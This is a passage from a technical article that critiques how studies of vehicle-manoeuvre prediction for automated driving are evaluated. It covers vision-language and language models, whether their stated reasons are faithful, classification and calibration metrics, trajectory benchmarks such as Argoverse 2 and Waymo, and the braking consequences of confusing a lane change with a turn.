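
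Errors are harder to trace when the model outputs only a decision for the ego vehicle. In one simulated cut-in, the original Senna selected "accelerate" and hit the merging vehicle, while Senna-2 decelerated and avoided it. Without a label for the merging vehicle, we can't tell whether Senna failed to predict the cut-in or predicted it and selected the wrong action.

Computing time is a reason not to ask about every vehicle, though. Senna took 0.58 seconds on a desktop graphics card to produce an answer of 11 *tokens*, the pieces of text a language model generates one at a time. A car at 25 m/s covers more than 14 metres in that time. An answer for 22 objects would be many times longer. Song and colleagues acknowledge that even their smaller model can't run ten times a second on a car's own hardware, so their planner reuses the model's latest output until the next one arrives.

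### What an accuracy of 0.92 shows

Chi and colleagues built their dataset from more than two million clips in eight public datasets, keeping about 80,000 that show unusual conditions: unclear road edges, temporary traffic rules, unexpected obstacles, or bad surfaces and weather. Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model with 72 billion parameters, generated the labels for other objects, and people checked them. Chi and colleagues then trained two smaller versions of the model, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, on 80 per cent of the clips and tested them on the rest. The table shows the share of correct answers before and after this training.

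| Question | 3B before | 3B after | 7B before | 7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed and path labels of other objects | 0.20 | 0.92 | 0.22 | 0.92 |
| Speed and path labels for the ego vehicle's plan | 0.56 | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| Pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists nearby | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Traffic lights | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.97 |

The apparently enormous gain in the first row is hard to interpret because Chi and colleagues don't publish the share of each class, the score for each class, the score of a program that always gives the most common answer, or the number of answers that failed only because of their format. They also don't say whether one wrong object makes a whole answer wrong.

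Their sample questions give some idea of how common each class is. Five of the samples ask about a total of 30 other objects, and the right answer is "STOP, STRAIGHT" for 26 of them. A program that always gave this answer would score 0.87. On the roadworks scene with 22 objects it would score 0.95, which is better than the trained models' average. Chi and colleagues picked these samples as illustrations, so they may not be typical, but a test set with a similar mix would be very easy.

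That would explain why the trained models do better on other objects than on the ego vehicle's plan, even though the question about the plan includes a navigation command such as "turn left". Stationary objects such as traffic cones are easier to predict than drivers. It would also mean that the untrained models did far worse than a program that always gives the same answer. They may have got the format wrong, or answered "KEEP" for objects that were standing still. In either case, part of the gain from 0.20 to 0.92 came from learning the test's conventions.

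As with LOKI, a high overall score can also hide complete failure on rare manoeuvres. If only 5 per cent of the objects were changing lanes or turning, a model could get all of those wrong and still score 0.92 by being right about 97 per cent of the rest.

The answers that count as correct may also never have been checked against what the vehicles did next. Chi and colleagues write that the large model generated "predicted motion intentions", and they don't mention comparing these with the five seconds of the future that each clip includes. If the annotators didn't make that comparison either, the score measures how well a small model agrees with a larger, related model's unverified predictions. They accept that relying on one model may have introduced biases, but consider the human checking sufficient.

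The score is probably based on far fewer than 80,000 clips. The question can only be asked when the source dataset includes detected objects, and it appears only in the samples from nuScenes, Waymo and Argoverse 2, which supply about 21,000 clips. Chi and colleagues also don't mention keeping clips from the same drive together when they split the data into training and test sets, so some leakage is possible.

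On this evidence, the trained models have learned the answer format and can tell standing objects from moving ones. We still don't know whether they can tell a lane change from a turn. Chi and colleagues label the two separately and could count how often the models confuse them, but they published only the total. Jiang and colleagues and Song and colleagues merge lane changes with turns in their scores, so the error can't be seen in their results. A benchmark that asks about the two manoeuvres separately, such as *TB-Bench*, is a better starting point for measuring it.

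### Fewer collisions in simulation

Chi and colleagues also tested the 3B model in NeuroNCAP, a simulator that recreates dangerous situations from nuScenes scenes. They compared a model trained only on nuScenes with one trained first on their own dataset and then on nuScenes.

| Collision rate | nuScenes only | Both datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle standing still | 68.0% | 70.0% |
| Head-on | 73.0% | 59.0% |
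| From the side | 71.5% | 65.0% |
| Published average | 72.5% | 65.5% |

The extra training reduced collisions with moving vehicles, especially head-on collisions, but the rate for stationary obstacles rose slightly. The rates for the three categories average 70.8 per cent before the extra training and 64.7 per cent after it, but no single set of weights gives both published averages. The improvement is six or seven percentage points whichever averages are used.

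The results don't show that better predictions of other vehicles caused this improvement, because the additional dataset also trains the model to describe scenes, find pedestrians, read traffic lights, choose and explain a plan, and predict the ego vehicle's trajectory. Any of these could have helped, and so could the extra images. The trajectory question seems a strong candidate, because the model has to produce a trajectory in the simulator. Isolating the effect of the question about other objects would require training the model on the dataset with and without that question and running both versions through the same scenes, which Chi and colleagues do not report doing.

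### Predicting lane changes from a written description

*LC-LLM* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives Llama 2, a language model with 13 billion parameters, a written description of a motorway scene instead of images. Unlike the question from Chi and colleagues, the description includes a motion history, consisting of the target's positions over the past two seconds. It also gives the target's current speed and type, the number of lanes, whether the target is in the leftmost, rightmost or a middle lane, and the type, speed and distance of up to eight surrounding vehicles.

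The model answers with a few observations, a manoeuvre (0 for keeping the lane, 1 for a left change, 2 for a right change) and the target's position at four points over the next four seconds. Training minimises

L = −Σ log P(next token | tokens so far, description)

where the sum runs over all the tokens in the correct answer. This is the cross-entropy from the previous section, applied to text. The manoeuvre is a single digit in an answer that probably has well over a hundred tokens, so most of the training signal comes from the observations and the coordinates.

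Peng and colleagues trained on 50 of the highD recordings and tested on the other ten. The table shows the average F1 score over the three classes, in per cent, and includes two conventional networks they rebuilt for comparison.

| Time until the lane change | LC-LLM | Transformer | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 s | 98.5 | 93.8 | 93.1 |
| 1 to 2 s | 98.9 | 91.7 | 91.3 |
| 2 to 3 s | 98.1 | 86.2 | 84.9 |
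| 3 to 4 s | 93.0 | 79.0 | 74.0 |
| All | 97.1 | 87.7 | 85.9 |

The bottom rows are the harder test, because the car is usually already moving sideways in the last second or two before a lane change. Between three and four seconds before the change, the language model still found 89 per cent of the left changes and 93 per cent of the right ones.

The test set, however, contains 8,000 examples of each class, so two-thirds of it is lane changes. The model misclassified 3.3 per cent of the lane-keeping examples as lane changes. If a lane change were coming in 2.4 per cent of moments, as in the earlier calculation, the model would give about 23 correct warnings and 32 false ones per 1,000 moments, compared with about 22 and 17 for the Bayesian filter with boosted trees. The two studies selected their examples differently, so this doesn't prove that the filter is better. But the language model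 has no clear advantage here, even though it has billions of parameters and the filter needs only a fraction of a millisecond on a laptop.

General knowledge of driving also seems to have contributed little. Before training on highD, the same Llama model had an average F1 score of 0.21, while a program that always gave the same answer would score 0.17. Llama 2 is an old model, and the Qwen models that scored 0.20 and 0.22 before training are small. These results are therefore a poor guide to what the strongest current models could do without special training.

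*LC-LLM* provides evidence on whether to predict a class at all. Peng and colleagues trained the model to predict only trajectories, only manoeuvres, or both. Adding the manoeuvre reduced the average trajectory error from 0.257 to 0.210 metres sideways and from 0.798 to 0.655 metres along the road. Adding the trajectory raised the F1 score for manoeuvres from 94.8 to 97.1 per cent. Each output improved the other, at least in this model, but the experiment didn't include a planner, so the effect on an ego vehicle's driving is unknown.

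### Whether the stated reason drives the answer

A language model can give a reason along with its label, and an engineer investigating a wrong prediction would like to rely on that reason. In one example from Peng and colleagues, the model predicts a left lane change "for overtaking", and its explanation cites a slow truck ahead and free space to the front left. The researchers compared 100 such explanations with reference explanations, deducting points for each mistake, and the model scored 97.2 out of 100.

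That score is less reassuring than it looks, because the reference explanations came from a set of rules. For example, a vehicle ahead that is slower than the target counts as blocking the lane, and a truck within 100 metres always counts as worth mentioning. The rules also use the outcome. If the target moved left from behind a slower vehicle, the reference reason is overtaking, even if the driver was making room for someone joining the motorway. The model has learned to reproduce these rules, so its mention of a slow truck doesn't show that the truck caused its prediction.

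One of Chi and colleagues' Waymo samples shows that a plausible reason can easily accompany the wrong manoeuvre. The correct plan for the ego vehicle is "KEEP, STRAIGHT", but in the question about reasons, which uses the same image, the car has decided to change to the left lane. The reference answer gives a truck parked in the right lane as the reason for the lane change.

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) distinguish two properties of a model's reasoning. Reasoning is *functional* if writing it out improves the model's decisions, and *faithful* if it reflects how the model reached them. Reasoning can be functional without being faithful.

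Foutter and colleagues examined Alpamayo, a family of driving models that write out their reasoning before producing a path for the ego vehicle. They compared a version trained on annotated examples with a later version that was trained further with rewards. For 200 scenes, an annotator judged whether the two versions' explanations differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. The researchers then checked which version's path was closer to the human driver's.

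The later version's sideways accuracy improved most reliably where its explanation had also improved. But its paths often improved where the explanation had stayed the same or become worse, and even where neither version's explanation fitted the scene. Foutter and colleagues call the link between reasoning and driving inconclusive, because some of these groups are small and one person made the judgements. Still, if the model's path depended heavily on its written reasoning, the path should rarely improve without a better explanation.

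Their remedy is a second model that checks five links: from the image to the description of the scene, from the description to the justification, from the justification to the chosen manoeuvre, and from both the manoeuvre and the justification to the path. Training with this checker raised their measure of faithfulness by 4 per cent over a model trained to match its actions to its reasoning, and by 18 per cent over one trained only on path error. They caution that passing all five checks is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, because a model could write a consistent story and choose its path in some other way.

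A stronger test is to change the supposed cause. If a model cites a fallen tree as the reason for a lane change, it should drive straight on when someone edits the tree out of the image. Foutter and colleagues built a set of edited scenes for this test, and the model trained with the checker was 1.6 times as responsive to the changes as a leading existing model.

All of this concerns the ego vehicle's own plan, but the same test would be easy to run on predictions of other vehicles, especially when the scene is described in writing. Peng and colleagues came close when they invented 240 scenes in which a neighbouring vehicle brakes or speeds up during the target's lane change, but they published only a few examples and no score. In their overtaking example, an engineer could raise the truck's speed from 87 to 130 km/h and change nothing else. If the model still predicts a left lane change,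 its prediction probably did not depend on the slow truck.

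## Scoring the predictions

The same scores work for a filter, a network or a language model, because they are computed only from its predictions and a record of what the vehicles did next. Suppose a classifier predicts the path class of 1,000 vehicles, with left and right counted as one class to keep the example small. The *confusion matrix* below shows how many vehicles of each true class received each prediction. The numbers are invented, but manoeuvres are rare, as they are in traffic.

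| True class | Predicted straight | Predicted lane change | Predicted turn | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 920 | 15 | 5 | 940 |
| Lane change | 8 | 24 | 8 | 40 |
| Turn | 2 | 6 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 930 | 45 | 25 | 1,000 |

### Accuracy, precision and recall

*Accuracy* is the share of all predictions that are right. The classifier's accuracy is (920 + 24 + 12)/1,000, or 95.6 per cent. A program that always predicted "straight" would score 94 per cent without ever detecting a manoeuvre. The classifier makes 44 mistakes compared with that program's 60, only about a quarter fewer.

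A lower accuracy can be a bigger achievement when the baseline is also lower. Kung and colleagues report 87.5 per cent accuracy on the Brain4Cars clips, where always choosing the most common class would score 39 per cent. Their model makes about four-fifths fewer mistakes than that baseline, though it has the advantage of using video of the driver's face.

Two other measures are calculated for one class at a time. *Precision* is the probability that a predicted manoeuvre occurs, which the planner needs when it acts on a prediction. The classifier predicted a lane change for 45 vehicles, and 24 of them changed lanes, so its precision for lane changes is 53 per cent. *Recall* is the probability that the classifier predicts a manoeuvre that is about to occur. It predicted 24 of the 40 lane changes, so its recall is 60 per cent. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision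 + recall).

| Class | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 98.9% | 97.9% | 0.98 |
| Lane change | 53.3% | 60.0% | 0.56 |
| Turn | 48.0% | 60.0% | 0.53 |

The macro F1, the plain average of the last column, is 0.69. It measures how well the classifier does when every class counts equally, however rare. The program that always predicts "straight" gets 0.32.

Wirthmüller and colleagues use *balanced accuracy*, the average of the recalls, which is 73 per cent here. It is not very sensitive to false alarms. If the classifier wrongly predicted a lane change for another 94 of the cars going straight, balanced accuracy would fall by only about three points, but the precision for lane changes would drop from 53 to 17 per cent.

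Precision also depends on how many vehicles of each class are in the test. If the three classes were equally common and the error rates stayed the same, precision here would rise to 66 per cent for lane changes and 75 per cent for turns, and recall would not change.

The cells of the matrix show how often the classifier predicted a turn for a lane change or the reverse, which none of these measures isolates. It predicted a turn for 8 of the 40 lane changes (20 per cent) and a lane change for 6 of the 20 turns (30 per cent). In total, it predicted a lane change or a turn for 50 of the 60 vehicles that made one, and 14 of those 50 predictions were of the wrong manoeuvre.

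Merging the two classes would count those 14 mistakes as correct and raise the accuracy to 97 per cent. Publishing the whole confusion matrix avoids this problem and takes little space, since even five path classes need only 25 numbers.

The counts also show how much evidence supports a score. Finding 12 of 20 turns gives a recall of 60 per cent, but with so few turns the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 39 to 78 per cent. Another classifier that found 14 of the 20 would not clearly be better.

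### Getting both labels right

A vehicle has a speed class as well as a path class, and the planner often needs both. Suppose a classifier gets the speed right for 95 per cent of vehicles and the path right for 95 per cent. Out of 1,000 vehicles, it makes 50 mistakes of each kind. If they fall on the same 50 vehicles, both labels are right for 950. If they fall on different vehicles, both are right for only 900. In general,

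share with both right = 90% + share with both wrong

where the last term can be anything from 0 to 5 per cent. If the two kinds of mistake were independent, it would be 0.25 per cent.

The mistakes probably overlap more than that. A classifier that fails to foresee a turn is also likely to miss the braking before it, and so predict "keep, straight" for a car that does "decelerate, turn right". The overlap can't be calculated from the two separate scores. Measuring it requires counting how often both predictions are wrong for the same car.

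The unit of scoring matters even more when a model labels a whole scene at once. If it has a 95 per cent chance of getting both labels right for each of 22 objects, and its mistakes are independent, it labels every object correctly in only 32 per cent of scenes. A published accuracy of 95 per cent is hard to interpret without knowing whether it refers to labels, vehicles or scenes.

### How early the prediction is right

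The confusion matrix counts every prediction equally, whether it came four seconds or half a second before the manoeuvre. Wirthmüller and colleagues define warning time in two ways, both ending when the car's centre crosses the lane marking. One starts at the first correct prediction, and the other starts at the point from which the prediction stays correct.

The example below shows why they differ. The classifier makes a prediction every half second. S means straight and L means lane change left. The last row shows a simple remedy for flicker, which is to change the label only when two consecutive predictions agree.

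| Seconds before crossing | 5.0 | 4.5 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prediction | S | S | L | S | L | L | S | L | L | L |
| After requiring two in a row | S | S | S | S | S | L | L | L | L | L |

The original prediction is first correct at 4.0 seconds but stays correct only from 1.5 seconds. It changes class five times when one change would be enough. With the remedy, the first correct prediction comes later, at 2.5 seconds, but the prediction no longer flickers, so the planner gets a stable warning one second earlier. Reporting only the first correct prediction would make the remedy look harmful.

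The random forest that Wirthmüller and colleagues tested first predicted a left lane change correctly 3.81 seconds before the crossing on average, and its prediction stayed correct from 3.11 seconds. For right lane changes, the times were 3.60 and 3.06 seconds. Their method can't record a warning time of more than five seconds, so some of the true times were longer.

Kung and colleagues report predicting manoeuvres an average of 4.35 seconds ahead, but their clips begin six seconds before the manoeuvre and the model needs a second of video, so the maximum possible is five seconds. Such averages also depend on how missed manoeuvres are counted. If a classifier predicts half the lane changes four seconds ahead and misses the rest, its average is four seconds when the misses are left out and two when they count as zero.

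Wirthmüller and colleagues set the decision threshold for each kind of lane change so that the false positive rate stayed below 1 per cent, to keep false alarms from inflating the warning times. This makes the comparison between their classifiers fair, but a rate of 1 per cent would still produce many false alarms in traffic.

Suppose a classifier with a 1% false-positive rate makes ten predictions a second for a car that drives straight for an hour. Of its 36,000 predictions, 360 will wrongly indicate a manoeuvre. If these errors come in half-second runs of five, the planner receives 72 false alarms in the hour. With five such cars nearby, it receives six a minute.

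The actual rate of false alarms may be even higher. Wirthmüller and colleagues appear to have set the thresholds on test data with equal numbers of left lane changes, right lane changes and lane-following examples. Half the examples that could cause a false alarm for a left lane change are therefore right lane changes, which their classifiers rarely mistook for left ones. Nearly all the false alarms must come from the lane-following examples, so an overall rate of 1 per cent would be almost 2 per cent during ordinary lane following.

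False alarms per hour of driving is a more useful figure than a percentage of frames, as long as the paper explains how it groups false predictions into alarms. At ten predictions per second, 360 false predictions could be one continuous 36-second alarm or 360 separate brief ones. Researchers can't calculate this figure from Brain4Cars, because it consists of separate five-second clips and has no long stretches of ordinary driving.

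### Scoring the probabilities

All the scores so far use only the most likely class. A planner that weighs several possibilities also needs accurate probabilities. *Calibration* is how closely the predicted probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated model gives a lane change a probability of 30 per cent, a lane change follows about 30 per cent of the time.

Three measures are common. In the simplest case there are two possible classes, such as keeping the lane and changing it:

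- The *Brier score* is the average of (p − y)², where p is the probability of the predicted class and y is 1 if the prediction was right and 0 if it was wrong.
- The *log loss* is the average of −ln q, where q is the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. It is the cross-entropy used in training, without class weights.
- The *expected calibration error* comes from grouping predictions with similar probabilities. For each group, take the difference between the average stated probability and the share that were right, then average these differences, weighting each group by its size.

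Lower is better for all three. With more than two classes, the Brier score usually adds up the squared differences for every class.

Suppose three models each predict what the same ten cars will do, and each gets eight right. Model A gives every prediction a probability of 80 per cent, and Model B gives every prediction 99 per cent. Model C gives 100 per cent to five predictions, all of them right, and 60 per cent to the other five, of which three are right.

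| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Log loss | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.19 | 0 |

Models A and B are equally accurate, but a planner relying on model B's probabilities would plan for one mistake in a hundred when the model makes one in five. Models A and C are both perfectly calibrated, but C is more useful because it separates the clear cases from the doubtful ones. The Brier score and the log loss reflect this difference, while the calibration error does not. The log loss penalises overconfidence most heavily, and it would have been infinite for model C if one of its predictions at 100 per cent had been wrong.

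A calibration error close to zero is therefore weak evidence on its own that a program's predictions are useful. In the matrix of 1,000 vehicles, a program that gave every vehicle a 94 per cent chance of going straight, 4 per cent of changing lanes and 2 per cent of turning would be perfectly calibrated, but the planner could not use its predictions to distinguish one vehicle from another.

An average over all predictions can also hide bad calibration in the rare classes. Suppose the 45 lane-change predictions in the matrix had an average probability of 90 per cent. Only 53 per cent were right, so the calibration error for this class would be 37 points, but it would add less than two points to the overall error. It is better to calculate the error for each class separately.

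Wirthmüller and colleagues give a real example of the effect of bad calibration. They made one forecast of a car's sideways position for each manoeuvre and combined them using the classifier's probabilities. They scored the combined forecast by the average logarithm of its probability density at the car's true position, which is the log loss with its sign reversed, so higher is better. The classifier was a small neural network trained on equal numbers of examples from each class, but about 94 per cent of the test data was lane following.

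| Weights for the three forecasts | Average log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| True manoeuvre, known in advance | −7.55 |
| Network's probabilities, corrected for class frequency | −7.61 |
| Class frequencies alone, the same for every car | −7.77 |
| Network's probabilities, uncorrected | −7.90 |
| Only the network's most likely class | −8.79 |

The correction given earlier for models trained on rebalanced data raised the density at the true position by about a third on average. It took the network from doing worse than fixed weights that ignored the car to doing almost as well as a perfect classifier.

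Using only the most likely class scored worst. That version also used the uncorrected probabilities, so part of its poor score probably comes from choosing lane changes too often. The rest comes from committing to a single manoeuvre, a problem described in the first section.

### Six guesses and one correct answer

Most current research predicts trajectories, and its benchmarks measure the distance between predicted and true positions. The *final displacement error* is this distance at the end of the horizon, and the *average displacement error* is its mean over all the time steps. Models usually produce six guesses, each with a probability, and the benchmarks often score only the closest one, which gives the minimum final and average displacement errors (minFDE and minADE). *Miss rate* is the share of vehicles for which no guess comes close enough. In Argoverse 2, a miss is a final error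 of more than two metres (*HiMAP*, 2026).

These scores can look excellent when the most probable guess is the wrong manoeuvre. Imagine a car that turns right into a side street, and a model that makes these six guesses:

| Guess | Probability | Final error |
|---|---|---|
| Straight at steady speed | 45% | 26 m |
| Straight, slowing down | 20% | 15 m |
| Straight, speeding up | 12% | 35 m |
| Lane change left | 10% | 28 m |
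| Turn right | 8% | 0.8 m |
| Turn left | 5% | 24 m |

The minimum final error is 0.8 metres and the vehicle doesn't count as a miss, so the prediction scores very well on both measures. But the model assigned the right turn a probability of only 8 per cent, and its most probable prediction was 26 metres off.

Allowing several guesses is reasonable because the recording shows only one of the possible futures. *PanguMotion* (2026) describes scoring the best of six guesses as a test of how well they cover the possibilities, and the error of the single most probable guess as a test of accuracy for practical decisions. Readers need both figures, which differ widely even for the leading models. The table combines results from *MoCAR* (Xu, Cheng and Sester, 2026) and *Streaming Real-Time Trajectory Prediction Using Endpoint-Aware Modeling* (2026), which introduced SEAM. All results are for single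 models predicting six seconds ahead on the Argoverse 2 test set.

| Model | Final error, most probable guess | Final error, best of six | Miss rate, best of six | Brier-minFDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeMo | 3.74 m | 1.17 m | 13% | 1.84 |
| DONUT | 4.06 m | 1.16 m | 14% | 1.79 |
| MoCAR | 4.08 m | 1.17 m | 13% | 1.83 |
| SEAM | 3.95 m | 1.24 m | 15% | 1.84 |

The most probable prediction is more than three times as far off as the best of six. Wrong manoeuvres and wrong speeds both contribute to that gap, but the distances don't show how much each contributes. A car at 10 m/s covers 60 metres in six seconds, so a 4 per cent speed error puts the prediction 2.4 metres off, which counts as a miss even if the predicted manoeuvre is right.

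Argoverse 2's main measure, brier-minFDE, takes the probabilities into account by adding (1 − p)² to the final error of the closest guess, where p is that guess's probability. In the right-turn example, the penalty is 0.92², or 0.85, and the score is 1.65. The penalty is at most 1, so giving the true manoeuvre a probability of zero raises the score no more than an extra metre of final error would.

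The penalties of the leading models are surprisingly large. For MoCAR, the difference between the last column and the best-of-six error is 0.66, while a model that gave each of its six guesses the same probability would have a penalty of 0.69. MoCAR may be poor at identifying the likely manoeuvre, or it may be dividing the probability among several guesses that are versions of the same manoeuvre at different speeds. We can't determine from the score which explanation is right.

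Xu and colleagues also split the Argoverse 2 validation data by how far the vehicle's heading changed. The three models they compared had miss rates of 28 to 36 per cent in the 3,007 cases with a change of at least 45 degrees, and 12 or 13 per cent in the rest. The overall miss rates were only slightly above the lower figures because the sharp changes make up about an eighth of the data. Straight driving dominates the average here, as it does for accuracy in the confusion matrix. The split is useful for turns but not for lane changes, which rarely change a car's heading by 45 degrees and so are grouped with straight driving.

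### How the Waymo benchmark averages over manoeuvres

Waymo's benchmark addresses the imbalance by varying the allowed error with speed. According to the rules on Waymo's *Motion Prediction* page, a model predicts the paths of up to eight road users in a scene. A prediction counts as a match if it falls within separate limits along and across the road user's direction of travel. A vehicle that starts below 1.4 m/s gets half the tolerance of one above 11 m/s, with a gradual increase in between. This is fairer than a fixed two-metre limit, under which a prediction that a creeping car will stand still could count as a match.

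The benchmark then sorts the road users by the shape of their true path into eight groups: stationary, straight, straight-left, straight-right, left, right, left U-turn and right U-turn. For each group it calculates the *average precision*, which depends on how the model ranks its guesses. Suppose two cars both turn right. For one, the model gives the right turn a confidence of 0.7 and straight on 0.3. For the other, it gives straight on 0.6 and the right turn 0.4. In order of confidence, the four guesses are correct, wrong, correct and wrong. The share of guesses so far that are correct is 1 at the first correct guess and 2/3 at the second, so the average precision is (1 + 2/3)/2, or 0.83.

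If the model had given the second car a probability of 0.6 for turning and 0.4 for going straight on, both matching guesses would have ranked above every wrong guess, and the average precision would have been 1. The miss rate is zero either way, because each car has one matching guess. Average precision therefore penalises confident wrong guesses, which do not affect the best-of-six measures.

The *mean average precision*, or mAP, is the plain average over the eight groups, so a U-turn group counts as much as the far larger group of vehicles going straight. As with macro F1, a model can't score well on straight driving alone. If two guesses for the same car both match, mAP counts the less confident one as a mistake, while *soft mAP* ignores it.

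Waymo ranks models by soft mAP, averaged over horizons of three, five and eight seconds and over the types of road user, and uses the miss rate as a secondary measure. The latest round of its contest for interacting road users, in 2025, ranked models the same way, as its *Interaction Prediction* page shows. Waymo held no formal contest in 2026, though its *Challenges* page says the leaderboards remain open.

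MTR v3 has the highest soft mAP on the test set for single road users, 0.497, in a comparison in *Mode-as-Sequence* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026). It uses laser-scanner data and combines several models. The paper's own ModeSeq also combines models, and reached 0.474 without laser data. For interacting road users, one guess has to be right for all of them together. The paper's Parallel ModeSeq led the 2025 leaderboard for this task with only 0.298, and had no matching guess in 38 per cent of cases.

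Distance and ranking measures can favour different models. On the same leaderboard, the entry "qcnet R braids" had a smaller best-of-six final error than the IMPACT model, 2.09 against 2.27 metres, but a much lower soft mAP, 0.19 against 0.27. Zhou and colleagues saw a similar conflict within one network when they changed the training to reward an early, confident match. The soft mAP rose from 0.414 to 0.423 and the miss rate fell slightly, but the final error rose from 1.15 to 1.19 metres. *Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting* argues that leading models are trained to suit each benchmark's measures, which conflict with one another. It proposes training a model to predict a probability distribution, then choosing the guesses that suit each measure.

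Soft mAP depends only on the order of the confidences, so a model could halve every confidence and keep its score. A high soft mAP therefore doesn't guarantee good calibration. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their probabilities have been tested only for ranking and that nobody has tested whether they suit a planner.

These benchmarks also do not measure flicker, in which a model's prediction switches from one run to the next. *SHARP* (2026) notes that the standard test divides each recording into past and future only once. SEAM runs three times on each Argoverse 2 recording, a second apart, but the benchmark scores only the last run. A model's score would not drop if its most probable prediction switched between a lane change and a turn in the earlier runs.

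Waymo's list of groups doesn't include lane changes, which is the largest gap for predicting manoeuvres. A lane change probably counts as straight, straight-left or straight-right, depending on how far the vehicle moves sideways, and may be grouped with cars following a gentle bend. If a model predicts a turn for a car that changes lanes, the prediction counts as wrong, but so does one with the right manoeuvre and the wrong speed.

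Researchers could measure the mistake without training a new model. They would apply the same labelling rule to the true trajectory and the six predicted ones, then add up the probabilities of the predictions that share a label. In the right-turn example, this gives 77 per cent for going straight, 10 per cent for a left lane change, 8 per cent for a right turn and 5 per cent for a left turn. They would then enter the vehicle in the confusion matrix as a right turn predicted as straight, despite its final error of 0.8 metres.

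## What happens to the plan when a lane change is taken for a turn

A confusion matrix gives every wrong label the same weight, although some may only make the ego vehicle brake a little more than necessary while others may leave it no room to stop. Mistaking a lane change for a turn can have either result, depending on which lane the ego vehicle is in.

### Alike at first, then different

A driver may slow down, signal right and drift right before either a lane change or a turn. Slowing from 8 m/s to 4 m/s for a tight corner takes two seconds at 2 m/s², and in that time the car may do nothing that distinguishes a turn from a lane change.

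Suppose the ego vehicle is driving at 14 m/s (50 km/h) in the right lane of a two-lane carriageway. The target is 20 metres ahead in the left lane, driving at 8 m/s. Just before a side street on the right, the target begins to move right. Turning right from the left lane is usually illegal, but Abdel Madjid and colleagues include turns from the wrong lane among the violations a predictor has to allow for.

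The table compares the two manoeuvres, using the four-second lane change and the 10-metre turning radius from the section on labelling rules. The car turns at 4 m/s.

| | Lane change right | Turn right |
|---|---|---|
| When the target is in the ego vehicle's lane | From about 1 s onwards | From about 0.6 s to 3.3 s |
| Its speed along that lane | 8 m/s | 4 m/s, falling towards zero as it turns away |
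| What the ego vehicle should do | Slow to 8 m/s and follow | Slow down more, let the car clear the lane, then speed up |

### How hard the ego vehicle has to brake

The constant braking needed to match the target's speed just before the cars touch is

braking = (difference in speed)² / (2 × gap)

If the target changes lanes and stays at 8 m/s, the speed difference is 6 m/s and the ego vehicle must brake at 6²/(2 × 20), or 0.9 m/s², which is gentle. The gap shrinks by 6 metres for every second that it doesn't brake. If the target turns and slows to 4 m/s, the speed difference is 10 m/s and the ego vehicle must immediately brake at 2.5 m/s².

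| Ego vehicle starts braking | Target changes lanes | Target turns |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 0.9 m/s² | 2.5 m/s² |
| After 1 s | 1.3 m/s² | 5.0 m/s² |
| After 2 s | 2.25 m/s² | No gap left |
| After 3 s | 9.0 m/s² | No gap left |

A two-second delay before a lane change is manageable, but a three-second delay raises the braking to 9 m/s², about the limit of good tyres on a dry road.

These figures assume that the target reaches its new speed instantly, that the ego vehicle's brakes act instantly, and that the cars may end up bumper to bumper. Keeping 5 metres between them would raise the 0.9 m/s² figure to 1.2 m/s².

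For the turn, the simplifications can overstate or understate how hard the ego vehicle must brake. If the target slows gradually, at 2 m/s², the ego vehicle needs to brake at only 2.1 m/s² instead of 2.5. But a turning car soon stops moving along the road. In the table's example, it clears the lane after 3.3 seconds, about 10 metres further on. The ego vehicle can then cover only 30 metres in that time, which requires braking at about 3 m/s².

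### Which mistake costs more

In this scene, mistaking the lane change for a turn makes the ego vehicle brake at 2.5 m/s² when 0.9 m/s² would be enough. Braking that hard is uncomfortable, and the driver behind may not expect it. The plan also has the ego vehicle speeding up after about three seconds, when a turning target would have cleared the lane but this one is still in it. By then the planner will have received many newer predictions, so it will probably drop that part of the plan.

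Mistaking the turn for a lane change is much more dangerous. The ego vehicle brakes at 0.9 m/s² because it plans to follow a car travelling at 8 m/s. If it corrects the classification after one second, it needs to brake at 4.0 m/s². After two seconds, the gap is 1.8 metres and the vehicle would need to brake at almost 19 m/s², which no ordinary car can do. The collision would also be more severe, because its energy grows with the square of the closing speed and is 2.8 times as high at 10 m/s as at 6 m/s.

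When the two cars swap lanes, mistaking a lane change for a turn becomes the dangerous error. The ego vehicle is in the left lane and the target is in the right lane, drifting left before a side street on the right, as in the first section. If the target is swinging wide before a right turn and stays within its own lane, the ego vehicle can drive on. If the target is changing lanes, the ego vehicle has to slow to 8 m/s. A planner that mistakes this lane change for a turn may drive on for two seconds and then have to brake at 2.25 m/s², or for three seconds and have to brake at 9 m/s². Mistaking a turn for a lane change only makes the ego vehicle slow down for a car that never enters its lane.

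A score could weight each mistake by how serious it is. The classifier in the previous section predicted a turn for 8 lane changes and a lane change for 6 turns. Suppose another classifier predicts a turn for 2 lane changes and a lane change for 20 turns. When the ego vehicle is in the left lane, a lane change mistaken for a turn might have a weight of 100 and the opposite mistake a weight of 5. When it is in the right lane, the two weights would be swapped.

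| | 8 lane changes and 6 turns mistaken | 2 lane changes and 20 turns mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| Number of mistakes | 14 | 22 |
| Cost with the ego vehicle in the left lane | 830 | 300 |
| Cost with the ego vehicle in the right lane | 640 | 2,010 |

The classifier that makes more mistakes is better in the left lane. No fixed set of weights would suit both lanes, so the weights have to depend on the scene.

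*Rethinking Trajectory Forecasting Evaluation* (2021) proposes weighting the errors in each vehicle's predicted trajectory by how strongly the ego vehicle's plan responds to a small change in that prediction. It calculates this response using a planning cost function learned from recordings of human driving. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) also evaluates predictors according to how critical the scene is. The 2021 method could give too little weight to mistaking a lane change for a turn, because it measures the effect of small changes and replacing a turn with a lane change is a large one.

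### When the speed label is wrong

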